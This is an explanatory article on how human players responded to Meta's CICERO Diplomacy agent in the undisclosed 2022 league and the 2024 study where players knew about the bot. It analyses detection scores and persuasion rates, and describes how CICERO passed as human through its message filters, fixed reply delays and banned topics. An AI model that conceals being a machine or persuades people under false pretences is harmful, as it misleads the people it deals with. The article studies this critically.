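# How human players judged CICERO's persuasion, cooperation and humanlikeness in Diplomacy

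## What is CICERO, and how was it tested on people?

CICERO is an artificial intelligence system that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies and fleets at the same time. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, announced it in November 2022. Programs had already beaten the best human players at chess, Go and poker, but those games don't depend on talking to opponents. Diplomacy players need each other's help and have to ask for it, which CICERO did in ordinary English, making promises in return.

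Two studies show how human players responded to CICERO's messages. In the late summer of 2022, Meta's researchers entered CICERO in an online league without telling the other players. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported the results that December in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) reported 24 games in which the human players knew that a bot was playing and recorded their plans and beliefs as they played. Both studies concern the 2022 system. Its language model is tiny by 2026 standards, and players' reactions to it are a poor guide to how they would respond to a current one.

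### The game

Diplomacy is set in Europe just before the First World War. Each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, and 34 of them are supply centres, each of which can sustain one army or fleet. Under the current rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and the other twelve start unowned. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. After each autumn turn, players count their centres and adjust their forces to match, so they usually add a unit for the next year if they have gained a centre and remove one if they have lost a centre.

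Luck plays no part in Diplomacy except in the draw that decides who plays which power. All units are equally strong, and a region has room for only one. Each turn, the players talk, then secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit. A fleet at sea can also carry an army across the water.

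The support order gives players a reason to talk to each other. A supporting unit gives up its own move and lends its strength to another unit, which may belong to a different player. The following example expands on an order that Bakhtin and colleagues use as an illustration. Germany has an army in Holland, which is a supply centre. France has an army next door in Belgium and wants Holland. If the French army attacks alone, it stays where it is because the two armies are equally strong. England has a fleet in the North Sea, which also borders Holland. If England orders that fleet to support the French attack, France has a strength of two against one and takes Holland, and the German army must retreat or disband.

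Only England can give the English fleet that order, so France has to persuade England to do it, and cannot check what England has written until all the orders are revealed. England takes a risk too, because a support counts only if it matches the move the other unit makes. If France changes its mind and sends the army to Burgundy, the English fleet has wasted its turn. England could also order the support without being asked, by guessing France's move, since a player cannot refuse support. Meanwhile, Germany may have been talking to other players too. If a second German army in Kiel had orders to support the one in Holland, the defence would rise to two and the attack would fail.

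A power can support its own attacks, but it starts with three or four units and several neighbours, and a unit that supports an attack does not move that turn. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that players often cannot make effective progress against others on their own and have to negotiate agreements or temporary alliances.

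Those agreements are not binding. Players may say anything during the negotiation, including lies, and then order whatever they want. Only one player can reach 18 centres, so every ally is a rival in the long run. A good player therefore has to win the trust of people who have good reason to doubt them, and judge which of those people's promises to rely on. Some people play a version without messages, known as no-press Diplomacy, in which the orders on the board are the only signals. CICERO built on earlier work by Meta's researchers on no-press Diplomacy and added negotiation.

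### How CICERO decides what to say

CICERO combines a planner, which works out moves, with a language model, which writes messages to suit them. The planner goes first.

CICERO starts by predicting the orders that every player will give this turn. It bases this prediction on the board, the recent moves and all the messages it has sent and received. It cannot see what the other players have written to each other. A model trained on human games makes the first prediction by estimating what people would tend to do in that position after that conversation.

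Copying people is not enough by itself. Meta's 2022 announcement, *CICERO*, gives the example of a player telling the bot they are glad it agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games, messages like that appear when there has been a real agreement. An imitation agent, which has only learned to copy human moves and messages, might therefore leave Paris even though it had agreed to nothing and the move was a blunder.

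CICERO's planner corrects for this by assuming that players want to do well but also play more or less as people play. Write π for a player's policy, the probabilities of the various orders that the player might give. The planner looks for the policy that maximises

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

given what it expects of everyone else. Here u(π) is the result that the player can expect from the policy, τ is the human-like opening guess, and D measures how far π has strayed from τ. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The number λ sets the price of straying. When λ is large, the forecast stays close to human habit, and when it is small, the forecast drifts towards whatever pays best. The estimates behind u came from a model that had learned by playing against copies of itself, with a penalty for departing too far from human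 behaviour. No messages passed in those practice games.

Messages affect CICERO's initial guess about what other players will do, and they can change its forecast a lot. Bakhtin and colleagues show a position in which CICERO, playing France, is fighting England and has just proposed that they stop. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France backs off, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls its own fleet back as agreed. If England answers that it cannot trust France, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack and keeps its armies on the coast. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate two more regions, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are, because giving up those regions would leave it too exposed.

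After making its forecast, CICERO picks the orders that do best against it, with a slight preference for orders that fit the conversation so far. To decide what to talk about, it then forms what its makers call an intent, which combines its own planned orders with a set of orders for the player it is about to address. CICERO's half is the move it actually plans to make at that moment. For the partner's half, it picks the set of orders that is best for CICERO from those the partner might plausibly give. Brown and colleagues count a set as plausible if it is at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both in the planner's forecast and in a model of the moves people tend to discuss in such a conversation. The intent also includes a rough sketch of both players' following moves.

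The language model then puts the intent into words. It has 2.7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Meta's team started with a model trained on text from the internet and trained it further on 40,408 games, containing about 12.9 million messages, that people had played online at webDiplomacy.net. The messages weren't labelled with intents, so the team trained another model to infer, from each message and the conversation before it, which orders the two players had in mind. On 194 test messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, the inferred orders included the right ones 97% of the time. The training data also included a label for each writer's strength as a player. In live games, the team set this label to the top fifth so that CICERO would write as better players do.

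CICERO's messages depend on its plan. In an example from Meta's announcement, CICERO plays France and plans to move into Burgundy with England's support, so it might write, "Hi England! Are you willing to support me into Burgundy this turn?" Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate an opening position in which CICERO plays England. If it plans to land an army in Belgium, it asks France to support the landing, but if it plans to help France into Belgium, it offers France its support.

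The model writes several drafts, and filters throw out those that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or would harm CICERO's position. CICERO reconsiders its plan each time it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest version at the deadline. A message from early in a turn could therefore describe CICERO's plan accurately when sent but be wrong by the deadline.

### The league of 2022

The league was a series of fast, or "blitz", games on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. CICERO took one seat in each of 40 games and people took the other six. Players had five minutes to negotiate before each set of orders, so a whole game fitted into two hours. The printed rulebook, written for face-to-face play, allows 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 before each later one. If nobody had won by the end of 1908, the eighth game year, play stopped. The players then shared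 the points in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held, so ten centres earned four times as much as five.

Over the 40 games, CICERO sent 5,277 messages to 82 different opponents. According to Brown and colleagues' list of how often each person played, 37 met CICERO in only one game, while 18 played five or more games each and filled 129 of the 240 human seats. Two of those 18 played against it eleven times. A large part of the league's evidence thus comes from a small group who had many chances to notice something odd, but the site hid usernames during play, so they could not have known which power was an opponent from an earlier game.

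The skill of these players is harder to establish. In an online Q&A with the Meta team, which answered as MetaAI_Official, someone who had played against CICERO three times recalled a wide range of skill and did not think anyone in those games ranked at the very top of the hobby. This is one player's impression, and the same player said that online Diplomacy is too fragmented for easy comparison.

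Nobody told the players that there was a bot in their game, although the site does give users a general notice that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI players. Brown and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to find out whether CICERO could pass as a person, and because they expected that players who knew about the bot would hunt for it and then treat it differently. This had happened in an earlier experiment with no-press Diplomacy, where several players said they had tried to identify the bot in order to attack it.

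After the research, the team told all the participants about CICERO, asked for consent to publish their conversations with it and gave them a way to contact the researchers. Wongkamjan and colleagues write that Meta also asked players afterwards whether any of their opponents had been a computer. Neither Meta's paper nor its supplement describes this question or reports any answers.

### The 24-game study

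The league had left open whether CICERO was good at communicating or only good at moving its pieces, so Wongkamjan and colleagues set out to examine this. They used the version of CICERO that Meta had released to the public. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, including Discord and Reddit groups, and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. Across 24 games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. Some people played more than once, so there were fewer than 69 individual players.

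The researchers told the players in advance that a computer was in the game, then had them do several things that ordinary Diplomacy players never do.

Before negotiating each turn, players entered the orders they had in mind, called their initial orders. For CICERO, the researchers logged the equivalent from its planner. During the negotiation, players marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each message they received as true or false. Under the instructions, lying included false statements about one's own moves, lies about other players, hedging about an alliance and anything else the player felt was deceptive. Players also guessed whether each of the other powers was played by a person or a machine. Afterwards, they completed a survey with statements to rate on a five-point scale and space for comments.

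This let the researchers compare what a player meant to do, what was said, and what the player did. In one of their examples, England proposes that Germany move a fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, supported by an English fleet in Norway. Suppose Germany's initial orders had sent that fleet to the North Sea. If Germany then moves to Sweden, Wongkamjan and colleagues count this as persuasion, because the final orders include a move that England suggested and that was not in the initial orders. If Germany agrees to the plan but attacks the English in Norway instead, they count a broken commitment, meaning an order that the player stated or agreed to but did not submit.

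The researchers had 27,665 messages to check, so they needed software to compare the moves players proposed with the moves they made. Trained annotators had rewritten 8,878 passages from earlier human games in a formal notation that records who is to do what and where. A program trained on these passages extracted the proposed orders from new messages. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an account from the engineering school where one of the researchers works, gives the example of Germany telling England that it would support an invasion. The team could then check whether Germany did so. The method works for promises about particular moves but not for vaguer ones, such as an offer to be allies. It also looks back only as far as the previous message, so it misses bargains that players reach over a long conversation.

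| | The league | The 24-game study |
|---|---|---|
| When | August to October 2022 | Published August 2024 |
| Games | 40 | 24 |
| Human seats | 240, filled by 82 people | 69, some filled by returning players |
| CICERO seats | 40, one per game | 99, three to five per game |
| Time to negotiate | 5 minutes a turn | 10 minutes a turn |
| Usual length | To the end of 1908, within 2 hours | About 14 movement turns, roughly 3 hours |
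| Recruitment | Players in an existing online league | Diplomacy forums, with pay of at least $70 a game |
| What players knew about the bot | Nothing specific until the research was over | Told before play that a computer was in the game |
| What the researchers recorded | Messages, orders and scores | The same, with initial orders, true-or-false marks, guesses about who was a bot, and a survey |

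### What each design can show

The league's great advantage is that people behaved naturally. They had chosen to play, most of them presumably thought their six opponents were human, and they had no special reason to be suspicious of any one power. When they decided whether to support CICERO's armies or accept its proposals, they treated it like any other player.

Meta's team did not measure what players thought. It did not ask them to rate trust, or ask during play who might be a machine. Players' thoughts have to be inferred from their messages and moves, which are ambiguous. A player who suspects a bot but doesn't mention it looks the same as one who suspects nothing. Persuasion is also hard to establish. Without a record of what a player intended before the conversation, a move that follows CICERO's suggestion may be one the player was going to make anyway.

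Wongkamjan and colleagues fixed both of these problems, but doing so meant telling players about the bot. A player who knows a bot is in the game may read every message with that in mind, including those from humans. Some may see no point in befriending a program, or no harm in lying to one. Using the true-or-false buttons on each message for three hours probably also made players more alert to lies. The researchers ran no comparison games in which people filled in the same forms without knowing about CICERO, so the results can't be corrected for the effect of that knowledge.

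Comparing how players treated CICERO with how they treated other humans in the same games partly addresses this problem, because the players had the same forms and the same warning in both cases. The comparison controls for general suspicion. It cannot separate players' reactions to what CICERO wrote from their reactions to believing CICERO had written it, because they were guessing at identities throughout and often guessed right by the end of a game.

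The study was also small, with only 24 games, and people did not play each power equally often. They played France 14 times and England five times. People filled 69 seats across the games, but no survey statement received more than 42 responses. Wongkamjan and colleagues collected no demographic information. They suspect that the number of messages in the early turns may have overwhelmed inexperienced players, and suggest that 15-minute turns might have led to better conversations.

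The two studies differ in more than disclosure, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. Players in the later, 24-game study had twice as long to talk, were paid, and played alongside several bots. A league player who disliked CICERO's manner could seek an alliance with five other people. In the 24-game study there were only one to three other people, sometimes on the far side of the map, and about three out of every four messages a human received came from CICERO, so many players had to deal with it whether they wanted to or not.

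## Could players tell that CICERO was a machine?

Players in the 2022 league showed almost no sign of noticing CICERO, but nobody asked them about bots while they played. Players in the 24-game study knew about the bot and had to guess which of their opponents were machines. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded from those guesses that people can reliably identify CICERO, but the score they report for guesses at the end of a game is about what a player would get by calling every opponent a bot.

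### What the league players noticed

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that CICERO passed as a human player in all 40 games. They found no in-game messages in which a player seemed to believe that an AI was taking part. In the chat after one game, a player mentioned suspecting that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead other players in the league to identify CICERO.

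At least one experienced player has said he had no idea that CICERO was a machine. Claes de Graaff, a chemist living in the Netherlands, had played Diplomacy for nearly ten years when he finished fifth in an online tournament that CICERO won under the name Franz Broseph. According to Khaleej Times' *How smart are the robots getting*, a reprint of a New York Times article, he learned several weeks later that he had lost to a machine. He said he was "flabbergasted" because the conversation had seemed so genuine. The name, a pun on the Austrian emperor Franz Joseph, is the sort of joke that Diplomacy players enjoy, but it could only have helped CICERO pass as human between games, because the site hid usernames during play.

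De Graaff's account is better evidence than the silence of most other players. A player who suspects a bot has little reason to say so during a game, when they can only write privately to opponents. Asking the suspected player would achieve nothing if it were CICERO and might offend a human ally. Telling a third player would give away information that could be useful, especially if the bot has weaknesses to exploit. Bakhtin and colleagues don't say whether they checked the messages that humans sent to each other or only CICERO's conversations. If they checked only CICERO's, they would have missed the messages in which players were most likely to voice a suspicion.

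Most players may also never have considered that an opponent could be a machine. In Alan Turing's "imitation game", his 1950 proposal for testing machines through text conversation, the judge knows that one of the two correspondents is a machine and has to work out which. The league players had no such task and were busy trying to win. Avoiding detection over 40 games by people who weren't looking for a machine is a real achievement, but an easier one than fooling a judge.

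Meta would have learned much more by asking players directly after each game, "Which of your opponents, if any, was a bot?" The answers would have revealed unspoken suspicions and how often players suspected each other. If a tenth of players had named CICERO and a tenth had named any given human, the suspicions about CICERO would have meant very little. Wongkamjan and colleagues state that Meta did ask players about computer opponents afterwards, but this doesn't help without the answers.

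### Why CICERO did not stand out

The league's five-minute turns gave players little time to study each opponent: 50 seconds, if they divided the time equally among all six. CICERO sent about 132 messages per game, or 22 to each opponent. A full game had 16 rounds of negotiation, so a typical opponent saw one or two of these messages per round.

Some of those messages contained mistakes. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the mistakes did not attract more attention because players were in a hurry and because humans sometimes make similar ones. Brown and colleagues give an example from a test game against one of the researchers. CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy whether it could move an army into Venice. It later told Italy that it didn't like the move, and Italy replied that Austria had suggested it. A league player who received that message could easily have thought it came from a flustered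 human holding six conversations at once.

CICERO would have made many more such mistakes without its filters. During development, experts labelled 1,810 messages from 11 games that the agent played against people, and marked 444, about a quarter, as nonsense. To catch such messages, the team trained 16 classifiers to distinguish real human messages from faulty ones. They made some of the faulty messages by swapping place names, for example changing "Move to Paris" to "Move to Picardy", and generated others with weaker language models that had little or no information about the board. Two of the classifiers specialised in numbers and in words like "can't" and "won't", because CICERO tended to miscount things on the board by one or two and to get negatives wrong.

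CICERO discarded a draft if any of the 16 classifiers scored it above that classifier's limit for nonsense. In live games, this removed about 53% of the messages that the language model generated. Most of the discarded drafts were probably fine. On the messages that the team used to set the limits, the filters caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all the messages. Only 24% of those messages were nonsense, so about two-thirds of the rejected messages were sensible. The team accepted this because a nonsensical message could lose CICERO an ally. On a separate set of 362 messages, the filters caught 83% of the nonsense.

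Simpler rules prevented habits that might have looked mechanical. CICERO could not send the same message twice in a turn, open a turn's conversation with a message of fewer than 20 characters, or send the same player two messages that short in a row. Language models tend to imitate their own earlier messages, so one dull reply makes another more likely.

Another rule blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", to keep CICERO away from subjects it knew nothing about. Human players chat about their lives, previous games and problems with the website, and a model trained on their messages does the same. CICERO had no information about these subjects, so it would have made things up. Even with the rule, it once mentioned a girlfriend. Further rules removed imitations of webDiplomacy's automatic notices and placeholders for personal details in the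 training data.

When writing the first message of a game, CICERO's language model had no earlier conversation to follow. Diplomacy experts therefore wrote a set of example openings, and CICERO's software added two of them, addressed to other players, to the model's input. The new message then took on their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the message written with the examples 73% of the time.

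Brown and colleagues recognised that unnatural message timing could also reveal a bot. They trained a model on human games to predict whether a player would write to someone at a given moment, so CICERO could leave a message unanswered, as people do. When it did write, it waited 15 seconds, or longer if planning and drafting the message took more time.

Brown and colleagues give a practical reason for the 15-second delay, although it looks like a disguise. Their training data did not record when turns began and ended, and the model often scheduled messages too close to the deadline or even after it. The team ignored the model's suggested waiting times and used a fixed delay instead. CICERO answered most messages within 15 to 30 seconds, a believable speed for a person typing a sentence or two.

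A person would struggle to keep up that speed with six opponents at once. CICERO used a separate machine for each conversation, and The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* calls its ability to handle six conversations an unfair advantage. This ability could also have been a clue that CICERO was a machine, but each opponent could see only one of the conversations. Strong human players also write a lot. The top 5% in Meta's training data sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player. In the league, CICERO received about 160 messages per game and sent 132, so its opponents had no obvious reason to find it too talkative.

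### Why Meta did not tell the players

Meta's team wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human. They also feared that players would hunt for the bot, as some had in the team's no-press games. Those players often failed to find it because there were no messages and they had only its moves to go on. Conversation would have given them more clues, and a Diplomacy player attacked by several others will usually lose, however good they are. If players had identified CICERO and attacked it together, its results would have depended on how people felt about bots as well as on its skill.

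These are good reasons for not telling players which opponent was the bot, but weaker reasons for not telling the league that some of its games would include one. webDiplomacy's general notice referred only to AI agents in *certain* game modes, and a league player could reasonably have assumed that league games were not among them.

Asking for consent after the research let players decide whether Meta published their conversations, but not whether to take part, because they had already played.

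The Diplomacy community seems to have been happy with the project overall. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* describes webDiplomacy's users as extremely receptive, and quotes a co-owner who said Meta had earned goodwill by rebuilding the site's dated interface. Andrew Goff, an expert player who worked with Meta's team, told Vice that the team had taken extreme care over privacy and redacted anything remotely personal. In the team's online Q&A, MetaAI_Official wrote that, judging from personal feedback, the league had been a really fun event for participants. None of these people is neutral, and their comments concern privacy and enjoyment. A player satisfied with both could still have preferred to know about the bot.

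The Conversation was more wary, noting that Facebook had already faced justified criticism for an experiment to manipulate its users' emotions, and that a computer able to persuade people and build relationships with them would be easy to misuse. Brown and colleagues similarly worry that a program like CICERO could defraud someone as well as teach them a skill. The possible safeguards they mention include rules requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings.

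Hiding from players that CICERO was a machine is fairly easy to defend, because they risked only losing a board game and already expected opponents to deceive them in it. This defence depends heavily on the low stakes.

### What warned players guessed

*FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*, a blog post written when Meta's paper came out, suggested repeating the study with players who knew about the bot, and perhaps offering a reward for spotting it. The blogger had heard from Mike Lewis, a member of Meta's team, that spotting the bot was sometimes surprisingly hard in the team's internal games, even for people who knew what clues to look for.

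The 24-game study did much of what the blogger had proposed. Wongkamjan and colleagues scored players' guesses about their opponents using the F-score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. First-time opponents of CICERO reached 0.77, and those who had met it before did better. The researchers concluded that players could identify the bot "reliably (but not perfectly)", and that CICERO could no longer pass as human once people knew such programs might be around.

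The F-score combines two measures. If the task is to find bots, precision is the share of the player's accusations that are correct, and recall is the share of the bots that the player accuses. With P for precision and R for recall, the formula is

F = 2PR / (P + R)

A player needs both high precision and high recall to get a high score. Someone who accuses only one opponent of being a bot, and is right, has perfect precision but poor recall if there are three more bots at the table. The formula gives no direct credit for recognising a human as human, which is a problem when most of the opponents are bots.

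In a game with three people and four copies of CICERO, each person faces two humans and four bots. A player who called all six opponents bots without reading any messages would be right about four of the six, for a precision of 0.67, and would identify every bot, for a recall of 1. The F-score would be 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67, or 0.80, almost exactly the average that the study reports for the end of a game.

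The table shows how other ways of guessing would score in the same game. Its last column gives the F-score if the task is to find the humans instead.

| How the player guesses | Correct guesses out of 6 | F-score for finding bots | F-score for finding humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone a bot | 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Calls everyone human | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin for each opponent | 3 on average | About 0.57 | About 0.40 |
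| Finds three of the four bots and accuses no human | 5 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

A player who calls everyone a bot scores 0.91 in a game with two humans and 0.67 in a game with four. Wongkamjan and colleagues don't give the number of games of each size, but with 69 human seats in 24 games, the average for this strategy must fall between about 0.76 and 0.81. The study's final average is at the top of that range, and the figure for first-time players is inside it. The average after the first turn, 0.58, is close to what random guessing would give. Players who guessed at random at first and called everyone a bot by the end would therefore produce roughly the published numbers without ever learning to tell a bot from a human.

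This comparison assumes that the researchers scored players on finding bots, though they don't say so explicitly. That is the most natural reading, because their chart of the scores describes the skill as "correctly identifying other players as Cicero". If they had scored players on finding humans, or averaged the scores for finding bots and finding humans, no blanket guess would get above 0.50 in a game with three people, and an average of 0.81 would be impressive. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to report how often players called another human a bot, but Wongkamjan and colleagues give only the combined score.

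Other signs suggest that the players could tell the difference to some extent. They admitted to lying to CICERO more often than to each other, and according to USC Viterbi's account of the study, they lied to it more once they had recognised it as an AI. Players who thought everyone was a bot would not have had this reason to treat CICERO and the humans differently. But even a modest ability to tell them apart could produce this pattern. The players were not especially confident, and fewer than three in ten survey responses agreed that the player could identify all the AIs.

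The better scores of returning players also have more than one possible explanation. These players may have learned to recognise CICERO's style, and they may also have learned that the games contained many bots. A newcomer who has heard that there is "a computer" in the game might look for just one, and a player who correctly names only one of four bots scores just 0.40. A returning player would know to accuse more people, which alone raises the score in these games. Keener or more skilful players may also have been more likely to come back.

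Warned players probably did better than chance at identifying CICERO, and they may well have improved as the game went on. The published scores don't show by how much, and they don't support the claim that players could identify it reliably.

### What changed between the league and the study

The warning made players in the 24-game study think about who might be a machine, which league players had no particular reason to do. Several other changes should also have made CICERO easier to spot.

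Turns in the study lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league. Bakhtin and colleagues had expected longer negotiations to be harder for CICERO, because players go into more detail when they have time. Khaleej Times likewise suggests that de Graaff might have realised CICERO was a machine if each round had lasted a little longer. The extra time also let CICERO write more. It sent about 205 messages per seat in the study, while humans sent 107. In its conversations with people it sent 6,960 messages and received 5,151, whereas in the league it had received more than it sent. A player looking for a bot might well have noticed this imbalance.

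The number of bots mattered even more. A league player received about 22 messages from CICERO in a game, while a player in the 24-game study received about 100 from its copies. Players in that study had three to five copies writing to them, so they could compare the copies and look for shared habits. League players heard from only one CICERO, and its messages arrived among those of five humans.

How to interpret a score also depends on the number of bots. A league player who called all six opponents bots would have been right about one, giving an F-score of 0.29. The same guess gives 0.80 when four of the six are bots, so scores from the two settings can't be compared directly.

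Some league players also met CICERO many times, but nobody told them after a game that one of their opponents had been a machine, so they had little chance to learn from those games. Returning players in the 24-game study knew they had been talking to bots, so they could start the next game with some idea of what to look for.

Neither study warned players and then asked them to find a single CICERO among five other people. That test would show whether a warning alone, without the extra bots, is enough for players to identify CICERO. Lewis's remark about Meta's internal games suggests that even informed players would sometimes have found this difficult.

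## Could CICERO change a player's mind?

CICERO sometimes talked people into moves they had not planned, but its attempts succeeded about half as often as other people's. In the 24-game study, 10.9% of CICERO's attempts to persuade a person succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's attempts to persuade each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that humans are more persuasive than CICERO. The gap is probably real, but it is based on only about 100 successful attempts, and some of it may be because players ignored a sender they thought was a bot.

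### What counts as persuasion

The study counts a suggestion as persuasion if the recipient submits the suggested order and it was not among their initial orders. Write m for the suggested order, I for the set of the recipient's initial orders and F for the set of their final orders. Then

persuasion = 1 if m ∈ F and m ∉ I, and 0 otherwise

where ∈ means "is in" and ∉ means "is not in".

In the researchers' example, England offers to support a German fleet into Sweden, and Germany moves the fleet there instead of to the North Sea. The order to Sweden is in F but not in I, so England has persuaded Germany.

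Under this strict rule, England would get no credit if Germany had already planned to enter Sweden, even if Germany had been wavering and the offer of support persuaded it to go ahead. England would also get no credit if Germany liked the idea but moved to Denmark to hold off France. And if England had only asked Germany to stay out of the North Sea, without naming another move, there would be no suggested order to look for.

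The rule can also overcount persuasion. If Germany switched to Sweden because France recommended it, or because a second look at the map showed that Sweden was open, England would still get the credit. Some of the recorded successes must therefore be coincidences, and the study doesn't estimate how many. Suggestions that CICERO's software prepared but never sent could provide an estimate. If players made 5% of those moves anyway, about 5% of the suggestions that CICERO did send would presumably have come true without any persuasion.

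### How software found the suggestions

The researchers extracted the proposed orders using abstract meaning representation, a formal notation that records a sentence's meaning as a network of actions and the things involved in them. A message about a move becomes a "move" action linked to the moving unit and its destination.

Diplomacy players leave a lot out of their messages. In the example, England writes "I will support you there", and the reader needs the map to know that "I" means the fleet in Norway, "you" means the fleet in the Skagerrak and "there" means Sweden. Annotators of the training messages could therefore see who was writing, the season and the current position. Of the 8,878 passages they annotated, 4,412, such as "Lemme think about your idea", contained no move or other game action, and only 598 spelled out all the information. Most of the rest left out something like the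 type of unit or its location.

The researchers trained a parser, a program that converts sentences into this notation, on part of the collection and tested it on messages from other games. They graded it with Smatch, which breaks the parser's network and the annotator's network into small statements, such as "the destination is Sweden", and lines the two networks up so that as many statements as possible agree. The score is the F-score for those statements, from 0 to 100.

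A general-purpose parser scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9, and adding each message's sender and recipient raised it to 65.4. Replacing pronouns with country names and spelling out abbreviated place names brought the final score to 66.6. The parser could get most of a sentence right but miss the one detail that mattered, or make a mistake that did not affect the suggested move, so this score does not mean that it interpreted two-thirds of the messages correctly.

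Some of the parser's mistakes were serious. When Italy agreed to retreat from Serbia if another player dislodged its unit there, the parser recorded a promise to move *to* Serbia. It also sometimes recorded a made-up move when a player had only written something like "Sure".

The final detector did better than these examples might suggest. When the researchers checked it on about 4,800 messages, its precision for persuasion was 0.81 and its recall was 0.72. This means that about four in five of the cases it flagged met the definition of persuasion, and that it found nearly three-quarters of the cases that did. An expert reading the messages and orders can confirm that Germany changed its plan to match England's suggestion, but can't be sure why.

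### How often persuasion worked

Wongkamjan and colleagues counted each suggested move as an attempt, and as a success if the recipient adopted it. People and CICERO both made attempts in about 8% of their messages. They report the four success rates but not the number of attempts or successes. The estimates in the table come from multiplying the number of messages by 8%, then by the success rate.

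| Sender and recipient | Messages | Attempts (estimate) | Success rate | Successes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 182 | 21.1% | 38 |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 557 | 10.9% | 61 |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 412 | 8.6% | 35 |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 1,066 | 7.0% | 75 |

People were about twice as likely to follow a suggestion from another person as one from CICERO. But they received so many more suggestions from CICERO that it probably changed more of their orders in total, about 61 compared with 38 changed by other people.

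Part of the reason is that there were more copies of CICERO than people. The 69 human seats in 24 games made roughly 70 pairs of people who shared a game. Each person in a pair could persuade the other, so there were about 140 chances for one person to influence another, compared with about 270 for a copy of CICERO to influence a person. Over a whole game, a person therefore changed an average of about 0.27 orders for each other person in the game, and a copy of CICERO changed about 0.23 per person.

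These figures are much closer than the success rates. CICERO sent each person about 26 messages over a game, while people sent each other about 16, and the extra messages nearly made up for its lower success rate. A player looking back on a game might not have noticed much difference in how often CICERO and a human neighbour had changed the player's plans, although CICERO needed more suggestions to do it.

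### How certain is the gap?

If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between people and CICERO, based on the estimated counts, would be 4 to 17 percentage points. That range is wide but does not include zero.

The attempts were not independent, though. One persuasive player could account for several of the 38 human successes, as could one pair of allies who agreed on a plan early and kept following each other's suggestions. Some people also played in more than one game. Messages from the same player or game tend to have similar results, so the 182 attempts provide less information than the same number from unconnected people would. If each provided only about 40% as much information as an independent attempt, the range would extend to zero. That is fairly strong clustering, but not implausible in a game built on alliances.

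The error bars in the study's chart show one standard deviation across the 24 games, which measures how much the rates varied from game to game, not the uncertainty in the average. Wongkamjan and colleagues give no significance test for the gap. They could get a sounder estimate by repeatedly drawing whole games at random from the 24 and recalculating the rates each time, which would keep messages from the same game together.

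Parser errors are a less likely explanation. When the parser misses a suggestion, it removes an attempt and perhaps a success, so the success rate may not change much. When it detects a suggestion that nobody made, it usually adds a failure, because the recipient is unlikely to order that move. These false detections would lower CICERO's rate relative to humans' if they were more common in its messages. But to explain the whole gap, nearly half of CICERO's apparent attempts would have to be false detections, and hardly any of the human ones. CICERO learned to write from human Diplomacy messages, so such a large difference seems improbable.

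The accuracy figures are rough. If the sample of 4,800 messages was typical, the detector would have flagged only about 36 successes in it. The researchers also don't give separate precision and recall for messages from people and messages from CICERO, the figures most needed to compare the two.

### Did players resist the message or the sender?

A player may reject a suggestion because it is bad, or because they don't want to deal with whoever made it. Refusing a human neighbour may make an enemy for the rest of the game. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players didn't expect CICERO to hold grudges. If so, refusing CICERO would have seemed to carry no such risk.

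The researchers could test this by using the players' guesses about who was a bot to compare CICERO's success rate among recipients who thought it was human with its rate among those who thought it was a machine. If the first rate were close to 21%, being taken for a bot would explain most of the gap. If both rates were near 11%, the cause would be what CICERO proposed or how it worded its proposals. The study doesn't report this comparison.

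CICERO's own behaviour as a recipient offers a partial substitute. It had no built-in way to distinguish messages from people and programs, so it could not discount a suggestion for coming from a bot. It adopted 8.6% of the suggestions it received from people and 7.0% of those from other copies of itself. These rates are based on about 35 and 75 adopted suggestions, respectively, so the difference between them could be due to chance. Most of the human senders' advantage disappeared when the recipient could not be prejudiced against bots.

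This fits the idea that human players were reacting to the sender, but it is far from proof, because CICERO's reactions are a poor measure of persuasion. A person might be swayed by a good argument or by gratitude for help two turns ago, while CICERO mostly uses a message to update its forecast of what the sender will do. Jonathan May, one of the study's researchers, told USC Viterbi that it doesn't react significantly to what other players say. People may have been much better at persuasion in ways that had no effect on CICERO.

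Meta's team had good reason to make CICERO hard to sway. Bakhtin and colleagues ran simulated games in which one agent faced six agents of another kind. Against imitation agents, an agent's results depended almost entirely on how many messages it sent. The imitation agents had learned from human games that frequent friendly talk goes with friendly moves, so an agent that sent enough messages could exploit them. Sending more messages to CICERO made almost no difference.

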